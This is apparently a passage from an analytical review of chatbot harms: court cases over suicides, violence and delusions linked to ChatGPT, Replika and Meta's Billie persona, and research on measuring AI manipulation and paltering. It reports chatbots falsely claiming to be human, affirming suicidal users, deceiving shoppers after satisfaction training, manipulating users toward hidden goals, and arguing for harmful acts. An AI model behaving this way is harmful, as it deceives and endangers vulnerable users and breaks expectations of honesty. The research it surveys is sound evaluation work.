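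Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's resolve, although they disagreed about whether he was psychotic. The judge made no finding on whether the chatbot had strengthened his resolve. The only effect on Chail's conduct that he accepted was that Sarai's words had led Chail to give himself up. Chail told police that he did so because, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live.

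Chail gave this account himself two months after his arrest, and he had an obvious reason to say he had changed his mind. If it is true, the reply of 11 December had no visible effect for two weeks, while he went on buying equipment and planning his death, but then it stopped him. A researcher who questioned him right after the conversation would have recorded that the reply had not dissuaded him.

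### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

The chatbot's influence is easier to trace in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events from the chat transcript and interviews with the family in the Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created. The whole transcript is about a thousand words long.

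He was the first to suggest a visit, telling Billie to come and see him in the United States. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious, and it soon wrote of feelings "beyond just sisterly love". When it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, he said he could visit Billie instead, and it replied that it could leave its apartment door unlocked. He asked several times whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address with a door code and asked whether to expect a kiss.

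In Searle's terms, the invitation was a directive, the promise of an unlocked door was a commissive, and the claim to be blushing was an expressive. All three depended on the false assertion that Billie was real, since a visit would be pointless if she didn't exist. Wongbandue seems to have understood this, because he kept asking whether she was real.

On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police. He set off for the station that evening anyway, fell near a car park about two miles away, and died three days later. The death certificate gives neck injuries as the cause.

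His wife pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city. Both his reason for going and the address came from the chat, so he seems unlikely to have made this trip without it. The link between the trip and his death is weaker, because he was confused and hurrying in the dark, and might have fallen on the way to any appointment. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real. Nobody can verify that, but his repeated questions make it plausible.

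This account comes from a journalist's investigation, not a court's. Meta declined to comment on the death but confirmed that an internal rulebook Reuters had obtained was genuine. Horwitz found no rule in it against chatbots telling users they were real or proposing to meet them. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed visible in small type under Billie's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

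### Deaths in the suits against OpenAI

Many of the suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT agreed with people or failed to object. At about four on the morning he died, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT told him that he hadn't vanished but "arrived", praised him, and wished him rest.

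That message contains almost no checkable claims and doesn't urge Shamblin to do anything. It functions as a farewell. Most people would protest if a friend announced a decision like his, so someone who gets a farewell instead can infer that the other party accepts it. Shamblin had already announced his decision, so the message can't have caused it, but an objection in its place might have changed his mind. It is for the court to determine whether earlier messages helped bring him to that point and what else was going on in his life.

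Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT allegedly influenced him by agreeing with him. Fortune (2025) reports that Adams's estate accuses ChatGPT of intensifying his "paranoid delusions" and helping to direct them at her. The police account does not cover what ChatGPT contributed. The delusions may also have begun elsewhere, since the estate's claim is that ChatGPT intensified them.

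The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October 2026. On the back of one of his last paintings he had written, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for flourishing) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT, and that the conversations convinced him that a character like his was bound to suffer. If so, he may have absorbed the idea more through repetition than through any single claim. But the count doesn't show who introduced the words, and a boy who was already reading philosophy might have brought them to ChatGPT himself. His father's account also leaves open what other troubles he had.

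The family of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI after he died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". The family says OpenAI failed to end dangerous conversations, even though it could detect them and already ended conversations when users asked for copyrighted material.

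### Where the suits stand

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the California suits into one coordinated proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 suits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Shamblin's among them. Coordination lets the parties share evidence and argue common legal questions once, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

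A federal judge also refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over the deaths of Adams and Soelberg, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling depended on whether the state cases would settle all of the federal suit's claims, not on what ChatGPT did. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

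The Raine family relies partly on strict product liability. A plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect and that this defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Causation is the harder requirement to meet when the product is a chatbot, because a chatbot affects users through conversation.

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The complaints give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users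 and make them dependent.

These suits are therefore largely about what OpenAI itself told its customers. A state could probably win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT's words caused any particular death, which makes its task easier than a family's. A victory would provide less evidence about perlocutionary effects.

Families have also sued Character.AI, a companion service. The best-known suit came from the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, who alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused his suicide. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), a suit linked to a teenager's suicide had ended in a mediated settlement. The settlement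 did not establish whether a chatbot caused the death.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

Several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT strengthened beliefs that were already becoming delusional. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him further into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions without a chatbot, so the dispute will be over how much worse ChatGPT made them.

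Chail's case offers better clinical evidence, because three psychiatrists examined him and could compare what he told them with his messages. They disagreed about whether he believed Sarai was real. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought Chail was a lonely young man who knew he was talking to software. Chail also described seeing three men, and Blackwood regarded them and Sarai as fantasies that Chail could call up at will. Dr Hafferty, who had been responsible for Chail's care for nine months at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had become psychotic and taken Sarai for a real being.

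The messages contain evidence for both views. Chail asked whether Sarai's love was only programming, which suggests he knew it was a program. But he didn't act on the answer, and kept planning to join Sarai after death. Hilliard gave weight to this and concluded that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app.

Part of that belief seems to have predated the app. Chail said he had heard a female voice as a child, and he told doctors that the voice and Sarai were the same person. The chatbot seems to have given the voice a name and made it respond to him. Sarai remained present to him after the conversations ended. In February 2022, six weeks after his arrest, Chail said that the three men had gone and only Sarai remained. Sarai disappeared after he started antipsychotic medication in March.

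A single patient's case can't show which of 5,000 messages affected the patient, or whether any did. The chat-log study by Sharma and colleagues covered far more people, but no psychiatrist had met them. To separate a chatbot's contribution from the course of an illness, researchers would need both the logs and a clinical history from before the first message.

### What a single case can show

A case can show that an effect is possible and how it came about. The most convincing evidence is a detail in the person's conduct that could only have come from the chat, such as the made-up address that Billie gave Wongbandue. The phrase on Mathias Habib's painting is weaker evidence of the same kind, since he could have met the idea elsewhere. Chail bought his crossbow before he first messaged Sarai, so the chatbot can't have been the origin of his plan, though it may have influenced the plan's last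 three weeks.

These cases can't show how common such harm is, because they usually become known only after a death or an arrest. If Sarai's remark about living had kept Chail at home on Christmas Day, there would have been no trial and probably no record of the remark. For the same reason, the record includes almost no one whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

A death soon after a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot that has no effect on suicide. At roughly the American rate of 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, 14,000 of them would still die by suicide within a year, and many would have used the chatbot in their last days. Researchers therefore need to look at what the chatbot said, but plaintiffs quote the lines that help their case. Shamblin's last exchange is disturbing, but a researcher would want to see the rest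 of the log, including any replies that urged him to get help.

A court case has no control group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Civil courts must still decide what is more likely than not, even when a researcher with the same evidence could decline to answer. A verdict against OpenAI would therefore be a judgement about one user, and a poor guide to ChatGPT's effect on everybody else.

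### Whether companies are responsible for fiction

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) rejects the argument that chatbot companies aren't to blame for what users do because the conversations are fiction, and people don't usually blame novelists for what readers do. The title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, after which people reported a rise in suicides among young men.

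The paper accepts Mallory's view that users are playing a game of make-believe. It then sets a modest test for moral responsibility, under which the maker of something is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

Goethe could hardly have predicted how each reader would take the book, and he couldn't change the copies he had sold. A video game studio can watch for abuse among players and change the rules. A chatbot company controls less of the text than a novelist or a game studio does, since users steer the conversation. That may not reduce its responsibility, because it can monitor conversations as they happen and change the product at any time. Replika's maker, for example, cut back its chatbots' erotic role-play after noticing that they were sexually harassing users.

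Voinea and colleagues add that companies make the fiction "leaky". A novel has covers and chapter breaks, but a companion chatbot appears in the kind of window people use to message their friends, remembers what they told it, and may say it missed them. Some users will lose track of what is fiction, and a company can foresee this without knowing which ones. They conclude that companies owe users reasonable precautions against foreseeable kinds of harm, and should consider withdrawing a companion chatbot if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them. These duties would narrow the responsibility gap that Löhr describes.

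A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has also argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Under the Oxford paper's standard, not knowing one user's plan is no excuse if violence planned with a chatbot's help is a foreseeable kind of harm. That is a moral standard, though, and the court may apply a different one.

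A more serious objection is that foresight and control don't establish that the chatbot made a difference. The paper opens by describing Chail as a man whose AI companion "actively encouraged" his plan. But according to the sentencing remarks, he had the plan months before the companion existed, and something the companion said apparently helped to end it. A company can be at fault for taking a careless risk even if nobody is harmed, but holding it responsible for a particular death or crime requires evidence that the conversation contributed. In most of these cases, that evidence is still in dispute.

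The idea of fiction also fits the worst cases badly. Wongbandue wasn't pretending that Billie existed. He asked whether she was real, and the chatbot gave him a false answer. The case against Meta is simpler if it is based on that answer, and it would be just as strong if no user had ever treated a chatbot as a fictional character.

The paper's proposed remedies include reminders, at key moments, that the chatbot isn't a person. Sarai itself gave Chail such a reminder on 18 December, but a day later it told him that their love was real. New York requires a notice when a conversation starts and at least every three hours after that. Wongbandue's entire transcript takes about five minutes to read, and he most needed a notice when he asked whether Billie was real.

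## Tests that look for manipulation in the chatbot's text

Developers want to know how a model will affect people before they release it. Court records exist only after someone has been harmed, and experiments need hundreds or thousands of participants, so developers often examine the model's replies instead. The simplest test checks whether the replies are true. More ambitious tests count manipulative tactics, check whether the model will argue for something harmful, or estimate what a listener would come to believe.

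### True replies that mislead

The savings reply would pass a fact-check because all six of its claims are true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harm this kind of paltering does. One of their examples is an assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

Their main test used an imaginary shop. An assistant had access to some or all of the features of three products, while the shopper saw only the prices. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another model labelled the replies, and a regression estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the shopper's decision.

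Before the training, paltering and unsupported claims did about equal damage. Afterwards, the damage associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the figure for unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Paltering was therefore the most harmful kind of reply, and a fact-checker could easily pass it. Outright falsehoods, which a fact-check would have caught, also became far more common. When the assistant knew that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it said otherwise 68% of the time, up from 12%.

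The labels are not very reliable, because people who read the same replies barely agreed on which ones were misleading. Their agreement was 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelling model matched the majority of readers 70% to 90% of the time, but that is weaker evidence of accuracy when readers disagree this much.

Liang and colleagues also proposed a "Bullshit Index", which compares a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns internally. The index is near 0 if the claims closely follow those probabilities and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after the training, which suggests that the model's claims about the products followed its internal probabilities less closely, rather than that those probabilities had become less accurate. Since the index scores only explicit claims, a model that misled people using only true statements could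 still score near 0.

### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) counted manipulative tactics and also measured what happened to the people who talked with the model. A judge model checked Gemini 3 Pro's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an outside group, attempts to make people doubt the sources around them, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception.

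The judge model agreed with expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline replies. Experts agreed with the model more than with lay raters, but their agreement with the model was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

None of the eight cues covers leaving out a fact or attaching caveats to only one option, which mattered a lot in the book-shopping experiment. The savings reply might count as a mild appeal to fear because it mentions "risks", or it might contain no cues.

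### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect on people in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a 0–100 scale before and after learning more about the subject.

About a third of the participants, the control group, learned by turning over cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one version, which the researchers call explicit steering, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it. In the other, non-explicit steering, it had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

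In the policy studies, people gave their opinions on real proposals, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. Participants could then act on their opinions, sometimes by giving up part of a bonus. They learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

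The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already leaned toward the favoured side moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. "Switched" means people who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint.

| Subject and outcome | One-sided cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
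|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
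| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini changed opinions and increased petition signing more than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both changed opinions and made people more likely to invest their bonus. In health, neither had a detectable effect on what people did, and the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer opinions than the cards.

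Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards they compared it with. Gemini strengthened fewer opinions in finance than the manipulative version did on policy or health, and its advantage over the cards there looks huge mainly because the finance cards strengthened only 17%. The health cards were much more persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. But Gemini also switched more people in finance than in the other subjects, so weak cards don't fully explain the ranking.

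The cards also limit what the study can show about manipulation, because a conversation differs from six cards in length, detail and responsiveness. Gemini's lead over the cards may be due in large part to ordinary argument. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

Results differed between countries on all 12 outcomes. India differed reliably from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their opinions on policy and to donate.

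The researchers conclude that findings on manipulation in one region may not hold in another. That is plausible, but these comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whether or not they talked to Gemini, the comparisons would show the same regional difference even if Gemini had an identical effect everywhere. To show that manipulation works differently in India, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the Gemini and card groups across countries.

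### More tactics without more persuasion

The judge model counted cues only in the policy conversations. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

One version of Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other, yet the two had nearly the same effect on people. The versions with more and fewer cues respectively strengthened 56% and 55% of opinions, switched 49% and 46%, and got 40% and 39% of people to agree to sign. None of these differences was statistically significant. The samples were large enough that a big difference would probably have shown up, but the extra cues could still have added a few percentage points.

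The study's main finding is that how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) does not reliably predict how far people change (efficacy). Individual cues predicted change no better. People changed their opinions less often when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was reliably linked to what people did. These are correlations, so Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

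The version with manipulative instructions did strengthen more opinions in finance than the version without them, and it both strengthened and switched more in health. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so the cues may not have caused the difference. In health, participants found the version without manipulative instructions more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which may be why it persuaded fewer people.

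The finding shows a limitation of any test that examines only text. Suppose a developer had trained the manipulative version of Gemini until it used cues as rarely as the other one. On the policy topics, a cue count would have shown a 70% improvement, but participants would have changed their minds about as often as before. A cue count also doesn't measure the persuasiveness of the remaining 91% of replies, which may persuade through evidence, emphasis or omission.

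Counting instances of manipulation in a chatbot's text is still useful for measuring process harm, which doesn't depend on whether the manipulation succeeds. Google DeepMind now includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it tracks, according to King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026).

Labelling tactics may also help users during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. People who used this interface shifted their beliefs 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than people who didn't.

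An earlier version of the interface helped one person explain a feeling "that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". But the benefit may not have come from naming the tactics, because the interface also revealed the hidden incentive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had already found that quoting a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect. An interface for ordinary chatbots would first have to identify the incentive.

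### Willingness to persuade

Researchers can test whether a chatbot would try to persuade someone even where an experiment on people would be unethical, as with recruitment for a terrorist group. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). The work came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and several universities.

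In APE, researchers ask a model to persuade a user, played by another model, of a statement. A judge model classifies each reply as an attempt at persuasion if it appears aimed at shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The 600 statements range from "cake is better than pie" through conspiracy theories to calls for serious violence.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, many did on conspiracy theories, and several did on clearly harmful topics. Some models had safeguards against helping with harmful acts that did not fully cover persuading others to commit them. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with a set of 100 harmful acts, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

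The results change quickly. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the same researchers say they told Google about the worst cases, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. The low rates for GPT and Claude show that developers can fix the problem, but Gemini's record suggests that a good result for one release does not reliably predict the result for the next.

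The method can support little more than a yes-or-no judgement. The judge model agreed with three human labellers 84% of the time on whether a reply was an attempt to persuade. It did badly when the researchers varied how hard the persuader was trying and asked for a finer rating. On a 100-point scale, it repeatedly gave certain scores, such as 85. If a judge model can't rate the strength of an attempt to persuade, its ratings are unlikely to show how well the attempt would succeed.

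APE also tests obedience more than inclination, because the researchers tell the model to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model covertly influencing people without being told to would be a different problem. A model could refuse to persuade anyone on every harmful topic in APE and still write the savings reply.

The update also disputes Google's interpretation of its own tests. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it manipulated more effectively. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimates were very imprecise and that the newer model changed beliefs considerably more on average, and they think it probably was more effective. The data seem too weak to support either conclusion.

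### Scoring a dialogue by what a listener believes

Listener-based tests measure how accurate the listener's beliefs are after the conversation, whatever tactics the chatbot used. An early example is *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024). One model answered questions about a long text that it could see only in part or not at all, with help from an assistant model that could see up to 5,000 tokens of the text. The score was the drop in correct answers when the assistant was misleading.

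Assistants instructed to tell subtle lies lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points compared with truthful ones. Assistants given a wrong answer labelled as correct lowered it by 15 to 23 points. A test based on signs of deceptive intent could have wrongly ranked the second group as less misleading, because those assistants had no instruction to deceive.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed the idea into a measure they call belief misalignment. One of their examples is a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. The researchers list facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage, and estimate how likely the buyer thinks each one is before and after the conversation. The score is:

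> M = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(after)| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(before)|)

Here φᵢ is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the listener's probability that it is true, and n is the number of replies from the speaker. Each term is the listener's error about one statement, and Σ sums these errors. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

The savings reply left out three conditions on Account A. A user who knows nothing about them might give each a probability of 0.5. All three exist, so the error is 0.5 for each, or 1.5 in total. After reading the reply, the user thinks Account A probably has no such conditions and gives each a probability of 0.1. The error rises to 0.9 for each, or 2.7 in total. With one reply, M is 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2, whereas a count of false statements would be zero.

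The result depends on which facts the researchers list. The reply also taught the user about the three conditions on Account B. If the user's probabilities for those rise from 0.5 to 0.95, the error on them falls from 1.5 to 0.15. The total error across all six conditions then falls from 3.0 to 2.85, so M is −0.15. By that score the user is better informed, even though the error on the other three conditions rose from 1.5 to 2.7 and the mistake still cost £15. Reporting the error for each fact separately would avoid this.

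Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on four kinds of dialogue: the house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and a negotiation. Human raters judged how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the number of false statements and 0.74 for a simpler measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction. With only 60 dialogues, belief misalignment's small lead over the simpler measure could be due to chance.

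The raters also judged conversations they had not taken part in, and a language model supplied the buyer's beliefs. The ratings show that belief misalignment fits what people call deceptive, but not that it captures what people in the buyer's position would have believed.

In the paper's formal description, the listener assumes that anything the speaker states is very likely true, but has no rule for drawing conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. This listener would learn about Account B from the savings reply but wouldn't form the false belief about Account A. In practice, the researchers ask a language model what the listener believes, so the score for a misleading omission depends on whether that model draws the same inference as a human reader.

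### Whether simulated listeners respond as people do

Because APE used simulated listeners, a full run took 10 to 30 minutes per model, and no human participant had to read an argument for joining a terrorist group. Researchers can also replay one conversation with many different simulated listeners, which they can't do with a person who has already heard the argument.

Changing the listener can change the model's behaviour as well as the measured effect. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated participants about policy. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real people. They could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no human was involved,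 which may explain part of the gap.

Simulated listeners have mostly matched people poorly in direct comparisons. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on online discussions in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance, at 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A test with such a listener would probably underrate the effect of the pleading and guilt that companion apps use when users say goodbye.

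For a stricter comparison, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. Six models then simulated each person individually. When the models were given a person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias toward one side. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

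The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and they ended up neutral too often. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and a persuasion test would require similar predictions. The simulations failed altogether without people's real starting opinions, and adding details about a person's age or personality didn't reliably help.

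Ordinary simulated listeners can be persuaded by messages that contain no argument. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, which said only that the statement under discussion was true or false. In one conversation, it moved a simulated listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's actual arguments left the belief at 0.03. Compared with five leading models, the repeating persuader ranked first with one type of simulated listener and second with another.

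Moore and colleagues then built a listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, in which each argument shifts the probabilities of some beliefs. With this listener, the repeating persuader came last. That is an improvement, but the evidence that the new listener resembles people is weaker. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the ordinary simulations, but a language model gave the scores. Its final beliefs were barely closer than those of the ordinary simulations to the final beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions.

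These weaknesses matter more when developers train a model against a simulated listener. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low in the house sale, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version. This training rewards the seller for keeping a language model well informed about the house. If human buyers draw conclusions from omissions that the simulated buyer ignores, the seller could get an excellent score and still mislead them. Researchers could test this by having a few hundred real buyers read the dialogues and say whether they think the house has a garage.

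## How to separate the effect of a reply from what it asserts

A survey of real buyers would show whether they think the house has a garage, but not how much of that belief came from the seller, since some buyers assume that any house has one. To measure the seller's effect, researchers need to know what the same buyers would have believed if they hadn't heard from the seller.

A causal effect is the difference between two outcomes for the same person, such as what a customer does after reading the savings reply and what that customer would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, because someone who has read the reply and opened Account A can't go back and choose again without having read it. With random assignment, researchers can estimate how much a reply changed a group on average, but not which members it changed.

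### Compared with what

In the invented savings experiment, 60% of people who read the one-sided reply chose Account A, compared with 45% of those who read a balanced one. Suppose a third group read no reply, and 70% of them chose Account A because they had seen its advertisements. Compared with the balanced reply, the one-sided reply led 15 more people in every hundred to choose Account A, which pays £15 less. Compared with no reply, it led 10 fewer in every hundred to choose that account, because it at least told them that Account B pays more. Both figures are correct, so whether the reply was harmful or helpful depends on what it is compared with.

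Tappin describes real cases of the same problem. One is a trial, reported in 2025, of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment. After four weeks, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders had improved more with Therabot than people on a waiting list for it. But waiting for treatment may make symptoms worse, which would exaggerate Therabot's benefit. The trial also provided no evidence that Therabot was as good as a human therapist, although the university's press release hinted that it was. The waiting list is still the right comparison for a patient who would otherwise wait for months.

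The comparison matters as much when people use chatbots to find information. In two experiments, people answered questions about American crime rates and vaccine safety after using ChatGPT, searching the web or doing neither. The ChatGPT and web groups both gave more accurate answers than the third group, but their accuracy did not differ detectably. A later British study found the same pattern with newer chatbots and more topics.

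Chatbots did less well against expert texts. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots with material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Chatbot users' beliefs were sometimes at least as accurate as those of people who read the expert material, and sometimes less accurate. So using ChatGPT might improve someone's knowledge, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on what they would have read instead. Most of this research used older models, so current chatbots could do better.

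When a chatbot sets out to persuade, its measured effect is large if the comparison is no message and smaller if the comparison is a written message. The evidence on whether it persuades more than a video advertisement is mixed. Tappin's essay mentions no reliable comparison with trained and motivated people, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide one by comparing chatbots with debaters and canvassers.

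Tappin argues that studies of how chatbots affect society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise be doing. That is hard to find out because browsing records miss what people do offline, and people misremember how they spent their time. The alternatives also change as chatbots spread, since the friend someone would once have phoned may now be busy talking to a chatbot. Social media researchers have had some success with time diaries, and with asking people to give up a service and recording what they do instead.

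None of this answers the narrower question of how much a reply does beyond what it asserts. Answering that requires comparing ChatGPT's replies with bare lists of the same claims, and people who give up ChatGPT don't start reading such lists instead.

### An invented decomposition

Suppose 3,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that Account A is the safer choice. Before rating, a third of them read nothing, a third read the six claims in the savings reply as a bare list, and a third read the full reply. The numbers in this example are invented.

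| What people read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No message | 50 |
| Bare list of the reply's claims | 54 |
| Full reply | 61 |

The total effect of the reply is 61 − 50 = 11 points. The bare claims produce 54 − 50 = 4 of those points, and the other 61 − 54 = 7 come from the rest of the reply, such as the talk of risks and the closing advice. On this calculation, nearly two-thirds of the effect comes from something other than the bare claims.

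It is hard to justify calling the 4 points "assertion" and the 7 points "beyond assertion", partly because people may take in less from a list. Suppose 60% of those who read the list understood and believed the claims, compared with 90% of those who read the full reply, because connected sentences are easier to follow. If the claims have the same effect on everyone who accepts them, that effect is 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7 points. The claims then contributed 0.9 × 6.7, or about 6 points, to the full reply's 11-point effect, which leaves 5 points for everything else.

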